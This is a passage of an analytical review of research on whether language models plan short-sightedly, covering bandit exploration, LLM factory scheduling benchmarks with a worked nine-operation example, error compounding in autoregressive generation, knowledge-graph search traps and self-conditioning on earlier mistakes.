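Some reasoning models now explore simple bandits well, but newer models still gather information poorly in harder tasks, and not always because of greed. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on three options with fixed payoffs and random strings as labels. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small reasoning model, had 15% of the maximum possible regret, the same as a standard version of UCB. Qwen3-32B had about 16%, and OLMo 3.1 32B had between 29% and 47%, depending on the story used to present the task.

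Suggestive labels undid much of this. When the worst option was labeled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3's regret rose to between 71% and 90% of the maximum, and Gemini's to between 17% and 27%. Gemini's regret was highest, at 56%, when it recommended clothes whose descriptions pointed to the wrong choice. The models also explored less when payoffs were positive than when they were negative, even though the differences between options were the same, apparently because they treated a positive payoff as good enough to stop searching. Each condition had only ten games, so the exact figures are uncertain.

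*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) distinguishes random exploration from directed exploration, the practice of trying an option because little is known about it. Reasoning increased models' directed exploration and lowered their regret when payoffs stayed fixed. When payoffs changed over time, even reasoning models showed almost no directed exploration.

Exploration can be poor without being greedy. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with four buttons, one of which turns red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the unusual one, and only that final answer counts. For these odds, the best strategy is to always press the available button that currently seems most likely to be the unusual one, which is itself a greedy strategy.

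Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the losses from misinterpreting the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but it cut the losses from collecting poor evidence by only 3.0 points. Several models interpreted the evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at collecting it.

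*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested how well some of the newest models choose which options to measure when measurements are noisy. It splits each model's shortfall into a loss from poor exploration and a loss from picking the wrong option at the end. These losses were 0.93 and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, and 1.02 and 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less from exploration (0.70) but more from its final pick (0.38), so its total was about the same. However, these models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

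More reasoning does not always help. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) let models check the height of a hidden curve at 48 points. The curve had one tall, narrow peak among seven low ones. A simple program that spread out most of its checks and then searched near the best point reached 97% of the maximum height on average. GPT-5 reached 72% with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 mini reached 77% with minimal reasoning but 58% with medium reasoning.

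Splitting the 48 checks among four separate attempts and keeping the best result raised the score of GPT-5 nano with medium reasoning from 48% to 96%. A single attempt could have checked the same points, so the model must have used its checks badly, probably by staying near the first peak it found. GPT-5 gained much less from splitting, reaching 75% with four attempts.

None of these experiments tested a leading model of late 2026, using full reasoning, on an ordinary bandit task. The bias clearly persists in models that reason little, but it is less clear how much remains in the strongest models when they reason at length.

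### What bandits leave out

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) notes that bandits have no state transitions, so a choice doesn't change the situation in later rounds. If the player knew every payoff, the greedy choice would be best in every round, and there would be nothing to plan.

Poor performance in a bandit is therefore a failure of exploration rather than planning, and a model that plays bandits perfectly might still plan errands badly, for example by buying the groceries before posting the parcel.

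A pick in a bandit affects what the player knows later. What the player learns from trying a new button is most useful early in the game and useless in the last round, so a perfect player would consider how many rounds remain. But UCB does well without looking ahead, since its scores depend only on past rounds, so a good result on a bandit isn't evidence of planning.

Schmied and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B on tic-tac-toe, where every move changes the board. Its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. It reached only 0.45 when the prompt did not list the legal moves, so part of its difficulty was knowing which squares were free. Tic-tac-toe gives no reward until the game ends, so it can't show whether a model prefers immediate rewards.

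A test of greedy planning has to give the model all the relevant facts and include a tempting step that does harm later. Researchers have built such tests for factory scheduling, where they use the Greedy Decision Ratio, and for graph search, where they count how often a model enters a trap.

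## Are language models greedy schedulers, and what does it cost?

In factory scheduling, the operation that finishes soonest may occupy a machine that another job needs more. Researchers often study this problem as a flexible job shop. Each job is a series of operations in a fixed order, such as cutting, drilling and polishing. Some operations can run on any of several machines, often at different speeds, and each machine handles one operation at a time. Assigning an operation to a machine therefore keeps other jobs off that machine until the operation finishes. It also determines how soon the same job's next operation can start, which affects the jobs waiting for the next machine. In a dynamic shop, new jobs arrive and machines break down while work is under way.

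The usual goal is a short makespan, the time at which the last job finishes. Finding the shortest possible makespan is NP-hard, so factories often use dispatching rules, which are simple fixed rules for choosing the next job or machine. Examples include "shortest processing time first" and "last in, first out". A rule for choosing the operation can be combined with one for choosing the machine, such as taking the machine that is free soonest.

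### The Greedy Decision Ratio

Cao and Yuan (2025), in *ReflecSched*, used language models in place of the dispatching rule. Whenever a machine was idle and an operation was ready, a program described the shop floor to the model and listed the available operation-machine pairs. The model reasoned in writing and picked one pair. A simulator then carried out the choice and moved to the next decision.

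To measure short-sightedness, Cao and Yuan used the Greedy Decision Ratio, the share of decisions that match the choice with the earliest immediate finish time. Over T decisions, it is:

GDR = (1/T) × Σ 1[aₜ = argmin over a in Aₜ of F(a)]

Here Aₜ is the list of available pairs at decision t, aₜ is the pair the model picked, and F(a) is the time when the operation would finish. The bracket equals 1 if the model's pick matches the greedy choice and 0 otherwise. The program listed only idle machines, so every listed operation could start immediately and the greedy choice was always the pair with the shortest processing time.

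Cao and Yuan tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and three sizes of Qwen3 on about 40 problems. They chose these problems from 400 random ones so that 24 dispatching rules would perform about equally well on average, which keeps the benchmark from favoring greedy rules. The ratios were roughly 80% to 90%, and fell for every model when Cao and Yuan added written advice based on simulated schedules. They conclude that the models have a strong greedy bias and that it stems from autoregressive generation.

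### One small factory, worked through

Cao and Yuan use a problem with three jobs, nine operations and three machines to show how much time greedy scheduling can add. Their greedy schedule has a makespan of 7.51 time units, compared with 6.51 for their better one. The table gives the processing times, reconstructions of both schedules, and an even better schedule. In each operation's name, the number gives the job and the letter gives the order, so 2c is the third operation of job 2.

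| Operation | Possible machines and times | Greedy schedule | Cao and Yuan's better schedule | Optimal schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | M2: 1.90, M3: 1.34 | M3, 0–1.34 | M2, 0–1.90 | M3, 0–1.34 |
| 1b | M3: 1.98 | M3, 1.34–3.32 | M3, 1.90–3.88 | M3, 1.34–3.32 |
| 1c | M2: 1.98 | M2, 5.53–7.51 | M2, 3.88–5.86 | M2, 3.32–5.30 |
| 2a | M1: 1.59, M2: 2.62 | M2, 0–2.62 | M1, 0–1.59 | M1, 0–1.59 |
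| 2b | M2: 1.71 | M2, 2.62–4.33 | M2, 1.90–3.61 | M2, 1.59–3.30 |
| 2c | M1: 1.94, M2: 1.20 | M2, 4.33–5.53 | M1, 3.61–5.55 | M1, 3.30–5.24 |
| 2d | M1: 0.96 | M1, 5.53–6.49 | M1, 5.55–6.51 | M1, 5.24–6.20 |
| 3a | M1: 1.08 | M1, 0–1.08 | M1, 1.59–2.67 | M1, 1.59–2.67 |
| 3b | M3: 2.22 | M3, 3.32–5.54 | M3, 3.88–6.10 | M3, 3.32–5.54 |

No schedule can have a makespan below 6.20. If 2c runs on machine 1, job 2 alone takes at least 1.59 + 1.71 + 1.94 + 0.96 = 6.20. If 2c runs on machine 2, it has to share that machine with 1c, and the makespan is at least 6.48.

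Cao and Yuan give two explanations for the greedy schedule's loss. The first is that it saves 0.05 time units locally by occupying a machine that other jobs need later. That figure matches operation 2a, which finishes at 2.62 on machine 2 but would finish at 2.67 if it waited for machine 1. The second is that the schedule mistakenly sends 1a to the faster machine 3, which 3b will need.

Neither choice caused the loss. Once 3a is on machine 1, the best possible makespan is 7.23 if 2a starts on machine 2 and 7.28 if it waits, so starting 2a was better by 0.05. The scheduler also had no alternative, because the program listed only idle machines and 2a on machine 2 was the last pair left. The optimal schedule also puts 1a on machine 3.

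The greedy scheduler's first decision lengthened the schedule most. It put 3a on machine 1 ahead of 2a because 3a was shorter. Job 2, which has the longest chain of operations, then had to start on machine 2, where 2a ran slower, and the best possible makespan rose from 6.20 to 7.23. Later, the scheduler put 2c on machine 2, where it ran faster but held up 1c, and that raised the makespan to 7.51. Together the two decisions made the schedule 21% longer than necessary. The other seven greedy choices did not lengthen it.

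### Does a high ratio mean a bad schedule?

In the same problem, the ratio is only loosely related to the makespan. The next table adds a perverse scheduler that always picks the pair with the latest finish time.

| Schedule | Greedy decisions | Makespan |
|---|---|---|
| Always the earliest finish | 9 of 9 (100%) | 7.51 |
| Always the latest finish | 5 of 9 (56%) | 7.52 |
| Cao and Yuan's better schedule | 6 of 9 (67%) | 6.51 |
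| Optimal | 7 of 9 (78%) | 6.20 |

The optimal schedule is greedier than the one Cao and Yuan present as far-sighted. Even the perverse scheduler gets 56%, because five of its decisions had only one option. The ratio also depends on the order of assignment, even when the resulting schedule is identical. In the optimal schedule, 1a and 2a both start at time zero, and the count is 7 of 9 if the scheduler assigns 2a first but 6 of 9 if it assigns 1a first.

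A problem with nine operations is too small to show what happens in a larger shop. The larger problems in Cao and Yuan's benchmark have 15 to 20 jobs and three to five machines, so a free machine will often have a queue, and fewer choices will be forced. But a ratio of 85% is hard to interpret without the ratio for optimal or near-optimal schedules on the same problems. Cao and Yuan compare the models only with the same models using their method.

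The way the benchmark was balanced further weakens the link between greed and poor performance. If all the dispatching rules perform about equally well on average, a model that copied a rule favoring short operations would have a very high ratio without doing worse than a typical rule.

Two features of the measurement may also inflate the ratio. For this test, Cao and Yuan sampled five answers per decision and used the most common one. If a model picks the greedy one of two options 70% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will be greedy 84% of the time. The ratio also counts choices made for reasons other than greed. In one of Cao and Yuan's examples, Qwen3-4B had to choose between the last operation of job 1, which took 2.99 time units, and the first operation of job 5, which took 1.85. According to the prompt, job 1 would have no work remaining afterward. The model misread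 this as meaning that the operation was already complete, so it picked job 5. That choice counts as greedy, but the rule "most work remaining first" would also recommend it.

A better measure would count only the greedy choices that raise the lowest makespan still achievable, and add up the increases. In the small factory, two decisions would count, with increases of 1.03 and 0.28. Computing this measure requires an exact solver, which is practical for small problems but not for large ones.

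The advice from simulations lowered the ratio and brought makespans about 2.8 percentage points closer to the best ones found. This fits the idea that greedy choices lead to longer makespans, but the method also shortened the prompt and gave the models information they had lacked, so the improvement may not have come from making fewer greedy choices.

### Autoregression or the prompt?

Cao and Yuan's experiments don't isolate autoregressive generation as the cause of greedy scheduling, because they didn't include a non-autoregressive model. The same models also became less greedy when the prompt changed, which is strong evidence that the ratio depends on the prompt and not only on how a model generates text.

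The setup itself also makes each assignment final. The model chooses one assignment at a time, and the simulator carries it out before prompting for the next. A person or a search program in the same position couldn't take back an assignment either. But the model can still write out the consequences of a choice before it names a pair.

The prompt told the model to weigh short-term gains against long-term risks and to avoid using a machine in high demand for an operation that could run elsewhere. It also gave the number of future operations that needed each machine, the work remaining in each job and the number of machines that could run each operation. If a model still picked the shortest operation with all this in its prompt, the instructions alone can't explain the choice.

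One experiment suggests that the models weren't working out future operations in detail. Cao and Yuan removed the block of fixed data on job structures and processing times, which made up more than 70% of the prompt. Makespans hardly changed, with a median ratio of nearly 1.0 between the two versions. A model needs that data to calculate when later operations would finish, so a model that had been doing this should have got worse without it. Cao and Yuan conclude that the models largely ignored the data, but the short summaries of demand and remaining work may already have contained most of what the models could use.

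The models' written reasoning suggests a habit learned from text. At one decision, Qwen3-4B had a single operation to place, which would take 1.78 time units on machine 1 or 2.66 on machine 3. In all five answers, its stated reason, in nearly the same words, was that minimizing the makespan means choosing the shortest processing time. Machine 1 may well have been the right choice, but the reasoning is wrong as a general principle. Shortest processing time first is a well-known rule for reducing the average time that jobs spend in a shop, which is a different goal from minimizing the makespan.

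The models also had trouble following rules that require no foresight. Cao and Yuan built more than 120 problems in which one of the 24 rules beat all the others, then told the models which rule that was. The models still did worse than the rule itself. This resembles the gap between knowing and doing that Schmied and colleagues found in bandits. Some of the models' losses therefore come from failing to carry out a simple procedure, which better lookahead would not fix.

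### Language models against simple rules

*DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026), a later benchmark by the same two researchers and a colleague, measures the loss in schedule quality more directly. Ten models scheduled 70 dynamic problems that ranged from lightly loaded shops to nearly saturated ones. The models saw the state of each machine, the processing times of the available operations and two worked examples, and the prompt asked for a decision directly. The table shows how much longer their schedules were, on average, than the best schedule observed for each problem.

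| Scheduler | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.01% |
| Best fixed rule | 1.11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.45% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.76% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1.88% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.93% |
| Median fixed rule | 1.94% |
| Worst fixed rule | 51.52% |

The differences between models are small, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Larger models were not consistently better, since Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B was statistically indistinguishable from the best of the 24 rules. Cao and colleagues describe the models as reliable imitators of good rules, not better optimizers. The models date from 2025 and most are small or inexpensive, so the results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

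The worst rule is the most informative comparison. Qwen3-8B beat SPT+SPT by 50.5 percentage points, so SPT+SPT must be the rule at the bottom of the table. It picks the operation with the shortest processing time, then the machine that will process it fastest. This is close to the greedy choice that the Greedy Decision Ratio counts, and nearly the same when only idle machines are available. When busy machines are also available, SPT+SPT can keep assigning work to a fast machine while others are idle, whereas a scheduler that compares finish times would account for the wait. Some of the 51.5% may therefore come from ignoring queues.

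Even so, a model that always followed SPT+SPT could not have come within 2% of the best schedules. DynaSchedBench does not report Greedy Decision Ratios, so the models could still have agreed with the rule at most decisions, as the optimal schedule does in the small factory, and departed from it only at the few where following it makes the schedule much worse.

Doing as well as the best rule isn't evidence of planning, though, because that rule doesn't look ahead. The rule, LIFO+LIT, assigns the job that arrived last to the machine that is free soonest. Half of the 24 rules came within 1.94% of the best schedules, so these problems leave little room for a far-sighted scheduler to do better. One likely reason is that jobs keep arriving. In a lightly loaded shop, the last job to arrive largely determines when work ends, and most sensible schedules finish soon after it.

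### The missing optimum

The gaps in DynaSchedBench are relative to the best schedule any tested method found, which may itself be far from optimal. If Cao and Yuan's two schedules for the small factory were the only ones known, the better one would have a gap of 0%, although it is 5% longer than the optimum, and the greedy one would have a gap of 15% instead of 21%. This kind of measure can't reveal a weakness that every scheduler in the comparison shares.

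It isn't obvious how to define the optimal schedule for a dynamic shop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals* (2026) describes the ideal benchmark as the best schedule computed in hindsight, with every arrival known. Computing it means solving one large optimization problem over the whole period, which takes too long for all but modest cases. The paper instead compares its scheduler with an exact solver that replans for up to 60 seconds whenever a job arrives, and with the best of ten dispatching rules for each problem. Nobody could know in advance which rule would be best, and it can differ between problems, so it is a harder standard than the best fixed rule in DynaSchedBench, which has to be the same for all 70 problems.

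Even if the hindsight optimum were known, a schedule's gap from it would not measure short-sightedness exactly, because the optimum uses information that no scheduler has at the time. Suppose a factory starts a four-hour operation on its only lathe, and an urgent order for the lathe arrives ten minutes later. The schedule will be worse than the hindsight optimum, but the decision may have been sensible. *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling* (2026) argues that good dynamic scheduling includes anticipating how future arrivals will change congestion, and uses a language model to forecast them. So part of the gap is unavoidable, part reflects poor forecasting, and part reflects failing to work out the consequences of known facts. Only the last part is short-sightedness in the sense of the parcel and the groceries.

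### More information and more tools

If models scheduled badly because they had too little information to plan ahead, giving them more should help. Cao and colleagues tested three levels of information. The basic level is described above. The middle level added statistics such as queue lengths and each job's slack. The full level also included facts about how the researchers had generated the problem, such as which machines would be bottlenecks.

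| Information and method | Average gap | Standard error | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, direct answer | 2.0% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Basic, chain of thought | 1.9% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Basic, with tools | 2.0% | 1.0 | 12.6 |
| Middle, chain of thought | 0.7% | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| Middle, with self-critique | 1.7% | 1.0 | 14.5 |
| Middle, majority vote | 2.7% | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Full, chain of thought | 1.7% | 1.0 | 8.6 |

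The models did best at the middle level and worse at the full level, a decline that Cao and colleagues call the "Observability Paradox". They suggest that the models struggle to find the useful signals in so much structured data.

The evidence for a paradox is weak. The average gaps at the middle and full levels differ by one percentage point, or about one standard error. The medians are much closer, at 0.25% and 0.35%, and 95% of the schedules at the full level had gaps below about 3%. One very long schedule could account for the whole difference, since among 70 problems, a single schedule 70% longer than the best one would raise the average by one point and produce a standard error of about one.

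A follow-up with Qwen3-8B also found no clear cause. On 42 problems, Cao and colleagues separately added meaningless padding, the problem's target statistics and the bottleneck scores to the middle-level prompt. None changed the average makespan by more than 0.2%, and no change was statistically significant. With the bottleneck scores, the makespan was 3.7% longer in the worst single case. Cao and colleagues now interpret the paradox as occasional bad schedules.

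The closest thing here to a test of lookahead is one of the tools, which simulated what would follow a candidate choice and returned an estimated completion time. With it, the average gap was no smaller, and the median gap fell only from 0.63% to 0.52%, while the models used about three times as many tokens as with chain of thought alone. If short-sightedness had been making the schedules much worse, an estimate of the consequences should have helped more. But on problems where simple rules already come close to the best known schedules, even a perfect estimate might not help much, and the models may also have used the tool poorly.

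### Writing the whole schedule at once

A model can also write a complete schedule in one answer, so it doesn't have to commit to one step at a time as it does in a simulator. Researchers have fine-tuned models to do this for job shops, as *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge* (2026) notes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling*, Sharma and Kunkel (2025) gave 21 models without such training a small problem in plain language. The models had to assign four computing tasks to three computers, accounting for the dependencies between tasks and the time needed to move data between computers.

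The optimal makespan is 9 hours and 20 seconds. Three models (o3-mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) found it, and Sharma and Kunkel count another twelve as near-optimal because their answers were within two minutes of it. But any valid assignment with correct timing would have met that threshold. Two of the tasks could run on only one computer each, which left nine possible assignments, and the worst of them takes 9 hours, 1 minute and 20 seconds.

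Some of the near-optimal answers were also impossible because the models had miscalculated the transfer times. GPT-4o mini reported a makespan of 9 hours and 8 seconds, and one version of Qwen 2.5 reported exactly 9 hours, both shorter than the optimum. Codestral 22B reported more than 12 hours and InternVL2.5 8B more than 20. Sharma and Kunkel attribute such large errors mainly to faulty arithmetic and to running independent tasks one after another. Running them in sequence wastes time from the start, so it isn't a greedy choice.

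The prompt may have misled some of the better models. It included advice against putting ordinary tasks on computers with special hardware, but the optimal schedule puts both flexible tasks on such computers. Following the advice gives a time of 9 hours, 1 minute and 20 seconds, which is what six models reported.

In any case, this problem couldn't have shown whether a model was greedy, because greedy choices produce the optimal schedule. The second task finishes soonest on the computer that already holds its data, and the last task then finishes soonest on the computer that holds the largest file it needs.

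## Do early mistakes spread, and can a model recover?

In the previous section's small factory, running one short operation first made the best achievable schedule a sixth longer, and no later decision could recover that time. Critics of autoregressive models suspect that something similar happens in long answers of every kind, because a model can't take back a token once it has written it. The best-known of these critics is the computer scientist Yann LeCun. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) cites a 2023 talk in which one of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

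### The compounding formula

Suppose each token has a probability e of being wrong, errors are independent of one another, and a single error spoils the answer. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a 1% chance of error on each of 200 tokens. Since 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13, about 13% of the answers would be entirely correct.

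The same formula implies that small improvements in per-step accuracy greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete without error. Sinha and colleagues solve it for length and find that a model that gets each step right with probability p has a chance s of completing about ln s / ln p steps without error. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, after about 693. So even if all the assumptions hold, the formula sets no fixed limit on the length of a correct answer.

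Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that it describes the systems people use. The calculation requires a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, an account of a 2024 interview, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports that LeCun has conceded that independence is a strong assumption.

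The result changes a great deal if errors cluster. Suppose a model misinterprets one problem in ten and gets 10% of its tokens wrong there, but none on the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of its 200-token answers contain no errors.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If a model misspells "groceries", the plan for the two errands still works, but if it puts the groceries before the parcel, the post office closes before the parcel is mailed. A 200-token plan may contain only five decisions that could make it fail. If the model has a 1% chance of error at each one and its other errors are harmless, the plan is right about 95% of the time.

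Whether the assumption about recovery holds depends on what counts as an error. LeCun defines an error as a token that takes the text outside the set of correct answers. If this means that no continuation could still end in a correct answer, few tokens are errors, because a model can usually write that its last step was wrong and continue. If it means only that the text now contains a mistake, the formula no longer follows, because the model may correct the mistake later.

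Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning at each step. With a 1% chance of leaving the track at each token and a 10% chance of returning, the text has about a 91% chance of being on track after 200 tokens. Even with only a 1% chance of returning, it has about a 51% chance, compared with 13% without recovery. Miranda proposes checking whether the model with recovery or the one without it better fits the success rates of real systems, but reports no results.

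Bachmann and Nagarajan also object that the formula, even where it is accurate, describes a model that can nearly always predict a good next token but occasionally makes an error while carrying out its plan. A program that checked each step and went back after an error could still recover a correct plan from such a model, but not from one that had never learned to choose well, such as the models that guessed the first node of a star graph.

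### Traps in a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues studied the effect of early choices by having models answer questions with a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things connected by facts. Suppose the question is which country a film's director was born in. To answer it, a model starts at the film and follows the link "directed by" to a person, "born in" to a city, and "located in" to a country. At the first step, the link "country of origin" also looks promising because the answer is a country, but it leads to the country where the film was produced.

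The researchers used three sets of questions. Most questions in the easiest set need one or two steps, and those in a harder one typically need two to four. Each question came with a piece of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer, so missing facts could not explain a failure. The default model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. They compared three ways of choosing a step:

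- Single-step choice takes the link with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores and takes the next step on the best one.
- Lookahead adds the score of each candidate link to that of the best link after it, and takes the candidate with the highest total.

Wang and colleagues measured short-sightedness by looking for "myopic traps", first steps that rank among the best by immediate score but put the answer out of reach, or much further away than another available step would. Every question with a trap also had at least one safe first step. The table gives averages over the three sets of questions.

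| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% |

Lookahead fell into far fewer traps, made its first error later and recovered more often. Wang and colleagues' own search method, FLARE, did somewhat better than lookahead. The team also sorted 50 failures by hand for each strategy on each set of questions, and found that short-sighted early steps were the main cause for single-step choice and beam search.

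This result follows partly from how the researchers defined a trap. They identified traps using the same immediate score that single-step choice maximizes, so that strategy was bound to favor them. The 55.6% therefore mainly measures how often the score was misleading, which is still useful to know because the score represents the model's judgment of which step looks best.

Beam search chose traps more often than single-step choice did on all three sets of questions, even though Wang and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy for short-sighted failures. They suggest that adding up immediate scores amplifies the bias in those scores. That could happen if a misleading link tends to lead to other links that also look relevant, giving the whole path a high total.

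Beam search nevertheless raised accuracy by 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the question set, when averaged over four models and two agent frameworks (the programs that connect a model to the graph). Its benefit must have come after the first step. Some traps only make the route longer, and a search that keeps eight paths has more chances to reach the answer anyway.

The trap and recovery rates also don't fit the accuracy figures. Beam search avoided a trap 28.1% of the time and reached the answer after 11.4% of first errors, so its accuracy should have been at most about 36%. But Llama 3.1 8B with beam search answered 68% of questions correctly in one framework and 75% in the other. For single-step choice, the rates imply a maximum of 47%, but the reported accuracies are 64% and 73%. The researchers may have measured traps only on questions that contained one, or the model may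 sometimes have known the answer without finding it in the graph. Either way, the rates are more useful for comparing the strategies than for estimating how often models fall into traps.

### Forcing the first step

Wang and colleagues also chose the first step for the model. When they forced a correct step, all the strategies performed equally well afterward, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. They report no figures for this experiment but conclude that early short-sighted choices are the main cause of failure on long tasks.

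An intervention like this is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of success rates. But the strategies may have done equally well after a correct first step because little remained to be done, such as a single step on a two-step question.

Universal failure after a forced trap may reflect the graph more than the model, because no later reasoning can help once a step puts the answer out of reach. Lookahead recovered from 22.4% of its own first errors but failed after a forced trap, so the errors it recovered from were probably milder. The experiment therefore shows that a bad first step can be fatal, but it doesn't test whether a model would recover when the answer is still reachable.

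### What the proofs establish

Wang and colleagues also prove three propositions about choosing by immediate scores. A choice between two doors illustrates all three. Neither door gives an immediate reward, but the right-hand door leads to a reward of 100 one step later.

| Door | Immediate score | Reward now | Reward at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |

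According to the proposition, the loss from single-step choice can be arbitrarily large. A model that chooses this way takes the left door because 0.9 is more than 0.1, and it ends up with nothing, even if the reward it missed was a million.

According to the proposition about beam search, a wider beam doesn't remove this risk. Suppose the search keeps eight partial paths, and there are nine doors that each score 0.9 but have nothing behind them. The search fills all eight places with empty doors and drops the good one before reaching the reward. Adding enough high-scoring dead ends produces the same result for any fixed beam width.

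According to the lookahead proposition, looking one step beyond the choice can be enough to avoid a short-sighted decision. A policy that simulates what follows each door gets 0 for the left door and 100 for the right, so it chooses the right door.

Lookahead has the same weakness further out, however. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues show that if a policy counts rewards over only k steps of a task with H steps, its loss can be at least

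R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where R is the largest possible reward for one step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a ten-step task, a policy that counts two steps of rewards can miss three of the largest rewards, because each one lies just past the point where it stops looking. (By this count, the lookahead in the example with the doors covers two steps.)

These are worst-case results, and they depend on fixing the scores first and then placing the reward behind whichever door has the lower score. Wang and colleagues state that they don't assume the score reflects future rewards. But a model given a description of what is behind each door can adjust its scores to match.

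If the scores equal the true future returns, the left door gets 0 and the right door gets 100, so single-step choice picks the right door without simulating anything, and beam search would also keep it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that greedy choice is always optimal with such scores. The propositions therefore show that choosing by a score that ignores future returns can be disastrous, but they can't show that a language model's scores ignore them.

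The accuracy figures suggest that these models' judgment, both from 2024, fell somewhere between the two extremes. On average across the three sets of questions and both frameworks, switching from single-step choice to lookahead raised accuracy from about 69% to 74% for Llama 3.1 8B and from about 74% to 80% for OpenAI's larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o made better choices under the same greedy rule, so its scores must have been more informative. But it gained about as much from lookahead as Llama did, so its scores still missed consequences only one step further on.

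### Slips that lead to more slips

A long plan can also fail even when every choice in it is right. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that involves no planning. They gave models a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models had the instructions and information they needed, so these were failures of execution.

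The error rate also rose as the task went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant rate. One possible reason is that longer texts are harder for a model to process. Another is self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues' term for a model becoming more likely to make mistakes when the text already contains mistakes it made earlier.

To separate the two explanations, they edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The length of the text stayed about the same. When the history contained no errors, three very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers increased, which suggests that greater size had largely solved the problem of long texts but not the effect of earlier mistakes.

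Sinha and colleagues suggest this comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation. After a long series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

Self-conditioning makes a model less likely to get back on track after a mistake, so it matters most in tasks where a few errors would otherwise be tolerable. It contradicts the compounding formula's assumption that errors are independent, but it doesn't lower the probability the formula calculates, which is the chance of a flawless answer, because that depends only on the error rate before the first mistake.

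Reasoning models did not show the effect. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the right result instead of continuing a pattern. The models' earlier reasoning is also not kept in the history, so they work out each turn afresh, and they did not refer to earlier answers in their reasoning.

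Other remedies worked less well. When the researchers asked ordinary models to write a chain of thought, accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy later collapsed. Reasoning models gained almost nothing from these instructions and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting the older turns helped more, but this is possible only because the running total makes them unnecessary. A model building a schedule still needs a record of which machines it has already assigned.

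A wrong total also differs greatly from a bad opening to a plan. For more realistic evidence, Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed attempts by agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store), and 48% on ALFWorld (a household simulation in text). In one WebShop case, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers caution that deciding which steps in these tasks count as mistakes takes judgment. The notes also cover only failures, so we can't tell from them how often agents recovered from early mistakes.

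These experiments make it harder to conclude from a failed plan that the model made short-sighted choices. A model whose plan breaks down at step 40 may have made a short-sighted choice at step 1 or misread a number at step 39. One way to distinguish these causes is to give the model a complete, correct plan. If it still fails, the problem is execution. If it succeeds with that plan but fails with its own, the problem is more likely to be its choices. Wang and colleagues ran a partial version of this test by forcing the first step, which corrected one choice and left the rest to the model.

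### Answering before the facts are in

Conversations are another way to test whether early mistakes persist, because people often explain what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one by one. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages give the numbers.

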